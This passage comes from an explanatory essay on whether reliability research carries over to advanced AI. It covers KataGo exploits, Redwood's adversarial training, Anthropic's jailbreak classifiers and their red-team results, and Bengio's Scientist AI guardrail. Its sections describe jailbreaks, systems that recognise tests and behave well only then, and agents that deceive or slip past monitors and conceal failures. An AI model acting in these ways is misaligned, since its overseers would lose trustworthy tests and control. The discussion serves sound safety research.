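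Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the quantum decoder is one sign that other systems have similar weaknesses, and image classifiers have had them for years. The Go experiments show that strong average performance is not enough evidence to rule out a weakness this easy to exploit, though they don't show that every capable system has one.

### Who would look for the mistake?

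One could reply that few systems face an opponent like this one. A tumour doesn't change its shape to fool a mammogram reader, and nobody trains for months to confuse a route planner. KataGo's history supports this. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, so they hardly mattered in ordinary use.

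Thousands of people used KataGo for years without trouble and without discovering the problem, which is bad news for anyone whose system has opponents. Fraudsters can reuse any kind of false payment that gets past a bank's software. Malware authors can often buy the software meant to detect their programs and test new versions against it in private. In war, an enemy has a strong incentive to learn which vehicles or decoys a targeting system misidentifies. Wang and colleagues also mention automated trading, where other traders can profit from a program's predictable mistakes, and self-driving cars, which few people would want to crash but a single person could exploit.

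How much an attacker can do depends heavily on their access to the system. Suppose a bank's software wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 kinds of fraudulent payment. A criminal who can try only ten a day without the bank closing the account needs about 1,000 days, on average, to find one that works. With a private copy of the software and a computer that tries a million a day, the search takes about 15 minutes. The attacker in the Go experiments also had a private copy, which was frozen and never changed in response to the attacks.

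Keeping a system secret helps but doesn't fully protect it, because an attack developed on one system may work on another. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. A fraudster may still profit at such low success rates. People who understood the idea behind the attack did much better, and used it against FineArt, whose code is not public.

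Companies can also limit the number of attempts, investigate the first suspicious loss, and change the system during an attack. These defences were not available for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues recommend research on the last of them. Changing the system mid-attack would not make the underlying network more reliable, but it would give an attacker less time to use any weakness it found.

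## An injury classifier, and whether reliability research carries over to advanced AI

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, trained a program to keep injuries out of fan fiction. The researchers expected some future AI systems to work where a single failure could be a catastrophe, and they wanted practice at building a system that never fails in one particular way. They used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophic failures because almost anyone can recognise an injury and missing one harms nobody.

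KataGo's developer was fixing a program people already used, while Redwood chose its task purely to learn about the method. That makes Redwood's project a good starting point for asking whether work on narrow systems will help with much more capable ones.

### A filter for fan fiction

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model wrote another.

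The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. Three rounds of adversarial training followed, the method that researchers later used on KataGo. In each round they collected new attempts to get an injury past the classifier, had contractors label them, and trained a new version on the results:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 of the training examples by hand.
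- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased the handwritten examples, which added 12,514.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed replacements in order of how far each would lower the score.

The final system discarded any sentence that scored above 0.18%, a threshold so strict that it also removed about a quarter of the harmless ones. This mattered little, because the language model could always write another sentence. When people compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

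### Two ways to measure failure

The researchers tested the classifier on 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final version missed two of these. It would have accepted about 74,000 continuations, so roughly one in 37,000 accepted continuations contained an injury. That rate is very good for a story generator but would be unacceptable if each failure were a catastrophe, since a system that produced a million accepted outputs a day would fail about 27 times a day.

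The version with no adversarial training also missed two, and one of the intermediate versions missed three. Differences this small could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, contractors would have had to label at least a million continuations to show that adversarial training had halved such a low failure rate. Waymo has the same difficulty showing a reduction in deaths per mile.

The researchers therefore also measured how long people needed to find a failure on purpose. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

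| How contractors searched | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

By this measure, adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to beat. The failures also seemed to become milder. The worst of ten examples that beat the first version mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst of ten that beat the final version only implied that a character's father had died. That comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of a few examples. Finding a failure in the final version still took only 44 minutes, which is not long for someone motivated to look for one.

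### Why Redwood lowered its claims

Redwood's first public account overstated the project's success. The researchers later added a note saying so and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. They had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, but fell well short. After the paper came out, one of them took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to write a graphic injury that the classifier scored at 0.10%, low enough for the filter to accept.

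They blamed part of this on how they had run the project. They had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. Contractors responded with borderline cases, so the training data contained few graphic ones. Many contractors also found one trick and repeated it, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would improve its results against those contractors but not its ability to detect injuries in general.

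The task is also a limited guide to advanced AI. The classifier often failed because it was too small to understand the sentence, and a larger model would have made fewer of these mistakes. The researchers most feared failures that greater ability makes possible, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false information. A system skilled enough to do this could also choose not to. The researchers concluded that future experiments should use failures that only a capable system can produce.

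They didn't regard the project as proof that the method fails. It involved so many avoidable mistakes that its result is weak evidence of what a better-run attempt could achieve.

### Narrow classifiers that guard general models

Anthropic now uses a similar arrangement commercially, guarding some of its Claude models with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. Each classifier is a narrow system that guards a general-purpose model.

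Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

People with enough time could still bypass the system. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. In a two-month test, 183 active participants failed to find one, but they were attacking an early version that also refused too many harmless requests. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system. It withstood their attempts for five days, but by the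 end of the seventh day four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs by checking conversations in two stages. A simple test screens every conversation, using numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a stronger classifier, and the system refuses only if the combined score from both stages is too high. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because an alarm there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

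The table compares four versions. A "serious failure" is a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Extra computing, relative to the older design | Ordinary requests refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
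| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic estimates that the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, which is a large saving. The company also says that refusals fell by 87%, but that is relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. They fell by about a third compared with the older design in the table.

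The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker than it looks. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up three or four serious failures, but there is about a 12% chance that they would turn up one or none. Redwood had the same trouble telling two misses from three. Experts outside Anthropic's paid testing programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic published its results.

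Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low failure rate of Redwood's filter to its strict threshold, which rejected one harmless sentence in four. Anthropic could not use such a strict threshold, because people with ordinary chemistry questions want answers. Its final system refuses about one request in 2,000. Searching for failures and then redesigning the system carried over much better.

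These classifiers are good evidence that work on a narrow system can make a general one safer against misuse, but they are not yet evidence about loss of control. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write a new constitution to cover misaligned models, but they tested the classifiers against people seeking forbidden information. If the model itself were the danger, the first stage would depend on numbers computed by the same model it was supposed to monitor.

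### The case that the problems are the same

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list that Raji and Dobbe criticised, is the best-known attempt to connect present accidents with future ones. It used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess to be rewarded for a clean room. The robot might also try something dangerous while learning, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are unsafe, and its owner can't check every floor it cleans. Researchers can study all of these problems in small systems today, and each has an obvious counterpart in a more powerful agent.

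Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that the list helped set the field's early technical agenda. They argue that AI safety should include all work on preventing harm from AI, from biased decisions to catastrophes, but they object to treating the field as a branch of safety engineering.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, are more favourable to the engineering view. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383, and sorted them by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, unsafe exploration during learning, and conditions that change over time. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and computer security have long worked on similar problems, and they see AI safety as a natural extension of that work.

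Their search ended in November 2023 and left out most research that had not been peer reviewed, although much work on advanced AI first appears without peer review. They also searched for words beginning with "robust", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness to noise. The smallest of their eight groups, "undesirable behavior", includes agents that resist correction, so they reviewed the least research on one of the problems closest to loss of control.

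The review establishes that researchers on present and future systems share many problems and terms, but this doesn't show that they can share solutions. Bridges and aircraft both suffer from metal fatigue, for example, but inspecting an aircraft as rarely as a bridge would be disastrous.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is concerned with "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. It discusses 29 research directions and the possible harmful side effects of each. In Critch and Krueger's view, making present systems safer helps only if the methods still work on much more powerful ones. A method that fails on those systems can do harm, because developers who trust it may release a system they would otherwise have held back.

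KataGo shows how such false security could arise. A retrained attacker exploited its weakness again soon after the first repair, so anyone who had stopped testing after that repair would have wrongly thought the weakness was gone.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raise a different doubt. They suspected that many benchmarks (standard tests) for AI safety mostly measure how capable a model is, so that a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They checked this in three steps:

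1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical questions.
2. They reduced each model's scores to a single capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.
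3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models:

```
correlation = 1 - 6 * (sum of d^2) / (n * (n^2 - 1))
```

Identical rankings give a correlation of 100% and opposite ones give −100%. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

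Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. For the two image benchmarks, they measured capability by ordinary accuracy at recognising images.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 98% |
| Knowing everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
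| Having confidence that matches accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Resisting images altered to cause mistakes (PGD) | −42% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They recommend that researchers focus on problems that will remain as models improve, since developers will make progress on the others anyway.

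The two image results matter most for reliability. More capable classifiers did much better on difficult photographs but were no better at resisting images altered to fool them. As with KataGo, average reliability seems to come largely from general ability, while worst-case reliability seems to need separate work.

The finding therefore weakens only part of the argument that reliability research carries over to advanced AI. Any kind of reliability that improves as models become more capable does carry over to advanced systems, but research on it may add little. Research on deliberate attacks could add more if its methods still work on stronger models.

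Because the method compares different models, it can't show what a particular technique does to one model. If a technique improved every model's honesty by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same, and so would the correlation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small even then. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

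### When a system can recognise a test

Ordinary testing assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the test, apart from chance and distribution shift. A system that can tell the two situations apart may break this assumption. If it recognises a fraction *q* of tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails at a rate *r*, then:

```
failure rate in testing = (1 - q) * r
failure rate in use     = r
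```

If *q* is 99% and *r* is one in 100, testers see one failure in 10,000, and running more tests only makes them more certain of that wrong number.

Even simple software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers designed it to do this. Some worry that training could accidentally produce similar behaviour in advanced AI, if a system learned that certain actions are penalised only when somebody is checking.

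Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt whether watching a model's behaviour can provide strong enough guarantees, particularly for more agentic models that might deceive people. One response is interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its outputs. This might reveal that a model treats tests differently from real use, but only if researchers understand the calculations well enough to recognise the difference.

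The argument is weak for most narrow systems. Epic's sepsis model applies the same formula to a patient's record whether or not researchers are studying the model. A general agent processes much more information about its surroundings and could detect a test from clues such as an implausible company name or suspiciously tidy files. Developers can make tests harder to detect by making them more realistic, which also reduces distribution shift. They can also monitor the system in real use, where there is no artificial setting to detect, but that may be too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

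Adversarial training could even make the problem worse, because its examples also serve as tests, which a model can learn to recognise. Redwood's researchers suspected that their classifier had learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. A capable agent could similarly learn to recognise the style of a safety test, and developers would then stop seeing failures in testing, even if the agent still failed elsewhere.

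### Random errors and consistent errors

How useful reliability research will be depends partly on how advanced systems fail. Old engineering methods, such as repeating a calculation and comparing the results, work well against random mistakes. They help less if a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, because every copy of it is likely to do the same.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between the two. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

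```
error = bias^2 + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error
```

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 4 has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 0. A model that answers 4 half the time and −4 the other half has a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error-incoherence is 0% and the second's is 100%. The researchers used a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

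The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a larger random share of errors, although they were about as accurate overall.

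In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, the share of error that was random tended to rise, but this trend was noisy.

In an experiment closer to the idea of an agent pursuing a goal, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the target, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it consistently.

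Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, many failures will look like those of an unreliable tool, even when the system is an agent. That would be encouraging for reliability research. Their results suggest averaging several answers to each question as one remedy, which reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers.

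If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, a majority vote of three runs will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the model gets the same 10% of questions wrong on every run, voting doesn't reduce the error rate. Voting is also much harder for agents that act in the world, because they can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, after comparing several attempts.

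However, the result supports only limited conclusions, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that is random, not the amount. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10, and its successor has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. The random share rises from 50% to 75%, although both kinds of error fall. For loss of control, the amount of consistent error matters more than its share, and a single consistent failure might be enough.

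Consistent errors don't necessarily indicate a wrong goal either. Epic's formula has no goals, but it always gives the same score for the same record, so all its errors count as bias by this measure. KataGo misjudged rings consistently enough for an amateur to exploit the weakness repeatedly, even though its goal of winning was the one its developers wanted.

The tasks leave out the most worrying case, in which developers train a model on the wrong objective. Most tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that with a wrong objective, bias could come to dominate as the model improves. They therefore think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

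The study is good evidence that capable agents will often fail the way unreliable tools do, especially on long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that they won't also fail by pursuing the wrong goals, because it barely tested the conditions in which that would happen.

### What each method needs in order to carry over

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases require a precise specification, a list of known hazards, and components that behave predictably, and that general AI doesn't meet these conditions. The developers of a large model discover many of its abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another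 company's model may not know when the supplier has changed it.

Lee and colleagues still want developers to use safety cases, but to keep updating them as they discover new abilities and failures. When no certain right answer exists, they want developers to compare the system with whatever it replaces. This helps with hazards that people can find in time, but it still depends on sound evidence from testing and monitoring.

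The table sets out the conditions for four methods. Incident reporting belongs with system safety.

| Method | Experience so far | What has to be true for it to carry over | How advanced AI could break the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Michigan's researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of cases | The system behaves in use as it does in tests, and testers know which failures to look for | An agent recognises the test, or has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test |
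| Monitoring | Anthropic's classifiers block most jailbreaks at little cost | The monitor can recognise harm in time to stop it, and the system can't deceive or disable the monitor | Harmful steps look harmless one at a time, or the agent learns what the monitor misses |
| Worst-case training | Redwood doubled the time people needed to find a failure; KataGo's repairs stopped known attacks but not new ones | The training examples resemble the failures that matter, and the system learns to avoid the failure itself | Developers can't safely produce a realistic example, or the system learns only to recognise the examples |
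| Incident reporting | Uber changed its braking rules after the crash in Tempe | People notice and report failures, and the early ones are small enough to survive and similar to later ones | The agent conceals a failure, or the first serious one is too large to recover from |

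## Scientist AI: a design meant to predict without pursuing goals

Testing, monitoring and incident reporting all become less dependable if an AI system can further its goals by hiding its failures. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a system that would know as much as the most capable agents but have no goals of its own, and so nothing to gain by hiding failures. In 2025, he and his colleagues named this design Scientist AI, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI is the best-developed current proposal for making very powerful AI a tool.

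LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares predicting without pursuing goals to the laws of physics. An apple falls the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree, and the law of gravity predicts the fall without favouring any result.

### The plan of 2025

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can affect the world. They argue that loss of control requires all three, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only output would be probabilities.

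The system has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The answer is an average over all plausible theories, weighted by how well each one fits the data and how simple it is. Suppose two theories about a new drug have equal weight, and one predicts that it kills nobody while the other predicts that it kills 10% of patients. A system that used only the first theory would rate the drug as safe. Averaging the two puts each patient's risk of death at 5%, which is a better basis for a decision.

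Karnofsky's tool searched for the best action and displayed it. Scientist AI, in its basic form, only estimates how likely something is, and the user decides which outcomes are worth having.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI in research. It could choose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. An experiment wouldn't help with this if every theory predicted the same result. They also hope Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

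Its other main use is as a guardrail for a separate AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the estimate is too high. Safety rules are often ambiguous, so the guardrail would also block an action that breaks any plausible reading of the rules. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it.

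The researchers plan to first adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. In the long run, they want to train the system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also imitate their goals.

### How one answer comes about

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the design. In an invented example of how it would work, a customer asks whether a small bank will fail within a month, and the training data include a newspaper column claiming that the bank is in trouble.

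An ordinary language model trained on a column that says a bank is in trouble may repeat the claim, because it learns to produce similar text. Scientist AI's developers would instead record the column as "this columnist wrote in May that the bank is in trouble", which is true even if the columnist is wrong. They would enter only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements into the data as facts.

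The system then has to work out what the column is evidence of. It uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely a claim was before the evidence with how well the claim explains the evidence:

```
P(trouble | column) = P(column | trouble) * P(trouble) / P(column)
```

Suppose 5% of such banks are in trouble. A column like this one appears about 60% of the time when a bank is in trouble and 10% of the time when it is sound. The probability of trouble is then 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 24%. A denial from the bank hardly changes this figure, because sound and troubled banks both issue denials. If half of troubled banks fail within a month and sound ones almost never do, the chance that this bank fails within a month is about 12%.

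The result of such a calculation is a posterior probability. The full Bayesian posterior covers every question anyone could ask the system, given all its data. No computer could calculate it exactly, so the developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might be relevant, such as "the columnist has bet against the bank's shares". The Predictor gives each statement a probability and averages over the possibilities, and the user can read the statements as an explanation.

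The Explainer must always include the disputed claim itself, here "the bank is in trouble", among its suggestions. This forces the Predictor to learn how likely claims are to be true, as well as who tends to make them.

Before the customer sees a number, ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, has to allow for the effect of publishing it. If the system announced a 12% risk, some customers would withdraw their money and the risk would rise. Suppose 20% is the figure that would still be right after people had reacted to it. The guardrail then compares the risk of harm if the system answers with the risk if it stays silent:

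```
log_odds(p) = ln(p / (1 - p))
increase    = log_odds(harm if answered) - log_odds(harm if silent)
withhold the answer if increase >= threshold
```

If the harm is the bank's failure, going from 12% to 20% is an increase of 0.61. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the customer gets no answer.

Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest", meaning that its estimates depend on its data and starting assumptions and never on the effects of those estimates. An honest estimate can still be wrong. The decision to withhold does depend on consequences, but for that decision the scaffold applies a written rule that people can inspect.

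### No reward for effects

The central rule of training is that developers must never reward or select a Predictor for what its answers cause. If they scored it on whether its published forecasts came true, training could favour forecasts that make themselves true. For example, a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing might start a run on the bank, and if the bank then failed, the forecast would count as a success. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings also break the rule, because a rating is an effect of the answer.

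Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset. Developers could add the bank's later failure to a future version's training data as one more observation, but they could not use it to correct the version that made the forecast.

The rule also restricts how a company chooses between trained versions. A company that trained five versions and kept the one that brought users back most often would break the rule, even if it had followed the rule while training each one.

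Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If two futures are equally likely under the starting assumptions, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts can influence the direction. A Predictor that obeyed the symmetry could not steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly toward −5. It could still steer toward 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden preferences but not all.

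### The theorem

No real training run will reach the exact posterior, so every actual Predictor will make errors. The theorem is about whether those errors could add up to something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, using it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They prove that:

```
P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) <= C * R
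```

If all the Predictors that could exist before training are grouped by approximate error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. Nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that *R* and *C* are small.

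*R* should be small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine Scientist AI as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make healthy users seriously ill. To let this happen to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, always in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. *C* should be small because training contains no signal that points toward harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

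The chatbot calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which Bengio and colleagues say they make only to give a sense of scale. One flaw can cause thousands of errors at once. A Predictor that had never learned that flattery can harm a vulnerable person would misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, *R* would be at least one in 10,000. KataGo's trouble with rings was a flaw of this sort, and it arose even though nobody had rewarded the program for losing.

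Bengio and colleagues reply that training would penalise a systematic misunderstanding because it would clash with other things the Predictor has learned, such as paraphrases and contradictions of the same statement. This should catch many flaws, but not one that training rarely exposes, like KataGo's. They accept that their estimate of *R* could collapse if the harmful errors were of a kind that many Predictors share.

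They also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that *C* is small. As computation increases, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it ends up safe if the posterior is safe. That argument doesn't cover the imperfect versions along the way, which include any version people will use.

### What nobody has tested

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, though a search that found none would not prove it.

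Several of the design's requirements still lack a method for meeting them. There is no finished procedure for turning the world's text into attributed claims. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had used the necessary Bayesian techniques only on specialised theories that were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate.

The Predictor might also fail to learn what "true" means outside science and mathematics. In history or politics, nearly all the data would record what people claimed. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to infer the facts behind the claims because one fact can explain many people's statements. If a thousand witnesses describe the same flood, a flood is a simpler explanation than a thousand unrelated stories. They propose checking this by asking the same question in different wordings and languages and comparing the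 answers. A widely shared mistake could pass that check, since it would produce much the same answer in every language.

Another open problem is that a network may contain knowledge that never reaches its answers. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the answers might omit some of this knowledge but would not contradict it, and that this is enough for safety. But if the omitted knowledge is that an action is dangerous, the guardrail lets the action through. The 2026 paper argues that for this to happen often enough to cause a catastrophe would again require a coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument still depends on *R*.

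An outside critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as an agent. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this objection by treating the Predictor's published answers as events whose effects the Predictor can estimate.

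### Predictions that influence the world

Even a system with no goals affects the world when people act on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote. There may also be several forecasts that would each be accurate if published. In the bank example, a forecast of 20% was accurate, but 90% would be too if publishing it started a run that gave the bank a 90% chance of failing. Something other than accuracy must then determine which forecast the system gives, and that choice greatly affects the bank's chance of failing.

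The 2025 paper's main answer was to ask the system about a world in which nobody sees its forecast. The system would estimate a 12% chance that the bank fails if the forecast is deleted at once. The forecast can't affect the outcome in that world, but the estimate may be wrong by the time a customer reads it, because publishing it can change the bank's chance of failing.

In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates the effects of each possible announcement, and the scaffold picks one by an explicit rule, such as choosing the consistent forecast with the least predicted harm. If no forecast would stay accurate, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. Bengio and colleagues accept Yudkowsky's 2012 concern that something must choose between messages by their effects, but they move that choice out of the neural network into code that people can audit. However, the audit is only as useful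 as the harm estimates, which still come from the network.

The guardrail also relies on silence being the safe option. Silence might harm the bank if customers noticed that the system answered questions about every other bank. A patient could die if a hospital alarm withheld a warning about sepsis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate harm

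The theorem covers harm that arises because the Predictor has, in effect, acquired a goal. It does not cover harm from errors caused by too little data or computation, or harm that people cause on purpose. Nearly all the failures of today's narrow systems are of these last two kinds.

Epic's first sepsis model had no hidden aim, but it was trained on records of when doctors suspected sepsis. A Predictor trained on the same records might do better, because it would treat a diagnosis as something a doctor recorded and not as a fact about the patient. But if the records contained too little information about early sepsis, it could only give an uncertain prediction. Under the theorem, a missed case would not count as a failure, because danger is defined by what the posterior predicts from the available data. The guardrail can't detect hazards that the data don't reveal, and the proof doesn't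 cover them.

Admitting uncertainty would still be better than KataGo's confident misjudgements. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, confident errors become very rare among the questions the system normally receives. This is reliability on average, and an opponent who can choose the questions will look for the exceptions. The theorem doesn't cover hostile questions, although Bengio and colleagues expect the design to offer some protection. It would record an instruction hidden in a web page as something the page's author wrote, and would have no reason to obey it.

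The theorem also does not cover the people who read the answers. Automation bias could still lead someone who has received a hundred good estimates to accept a bad one.

Honesty doesn't prevent misuse. If someone asks which of 40,000 molecules is the most poisonous, the honest answer is harmful. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed biological weapons, explosives and tailored propaganda among the possible misuses. A guardrail could block such questions, but only while whoever controls the system wants to keep it. Bengio and colleagues write that technical measures can't solve this alone and that laws and treaties are also necessary.

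A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's master program.

### Who would do the acting

Bengio and colleagues expect people to keep using agents. In their design, any agency comes from the scaffold, from people, or from a separate agent that the Predictor checks. The scaffold can search the web, query databases or run simulations to improve an answer, as long as nobody trains the Predictor on what those actions achieve. The scaffold's goals would then be written in code, where an auditor could read them.

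This helps only if the code contains the goals. A scaffold might consist of ten readable lines of code that send each task to an ordinary AI agent and use the Predictor to check whether the agent's plan is safe. The plan and any hidden aim behind it would then come from the agent's neural network. Safety would depend entirely on this guardrail, and the theorem does not cover agents built around the Predictor or several Predictors that interact.

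Wiblin, summarising a 2026 interview with Bengio, says the demand for agents was until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Gwern made a similar economic argument against tools in general. Bengio now believes that developers can extend the Predictor into a capable agent and keep the safety guarantees. If he is right, the objection is much weaker, but the result would no longer be Tool AI. People would have to trust that an agent with an honest component is safe, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

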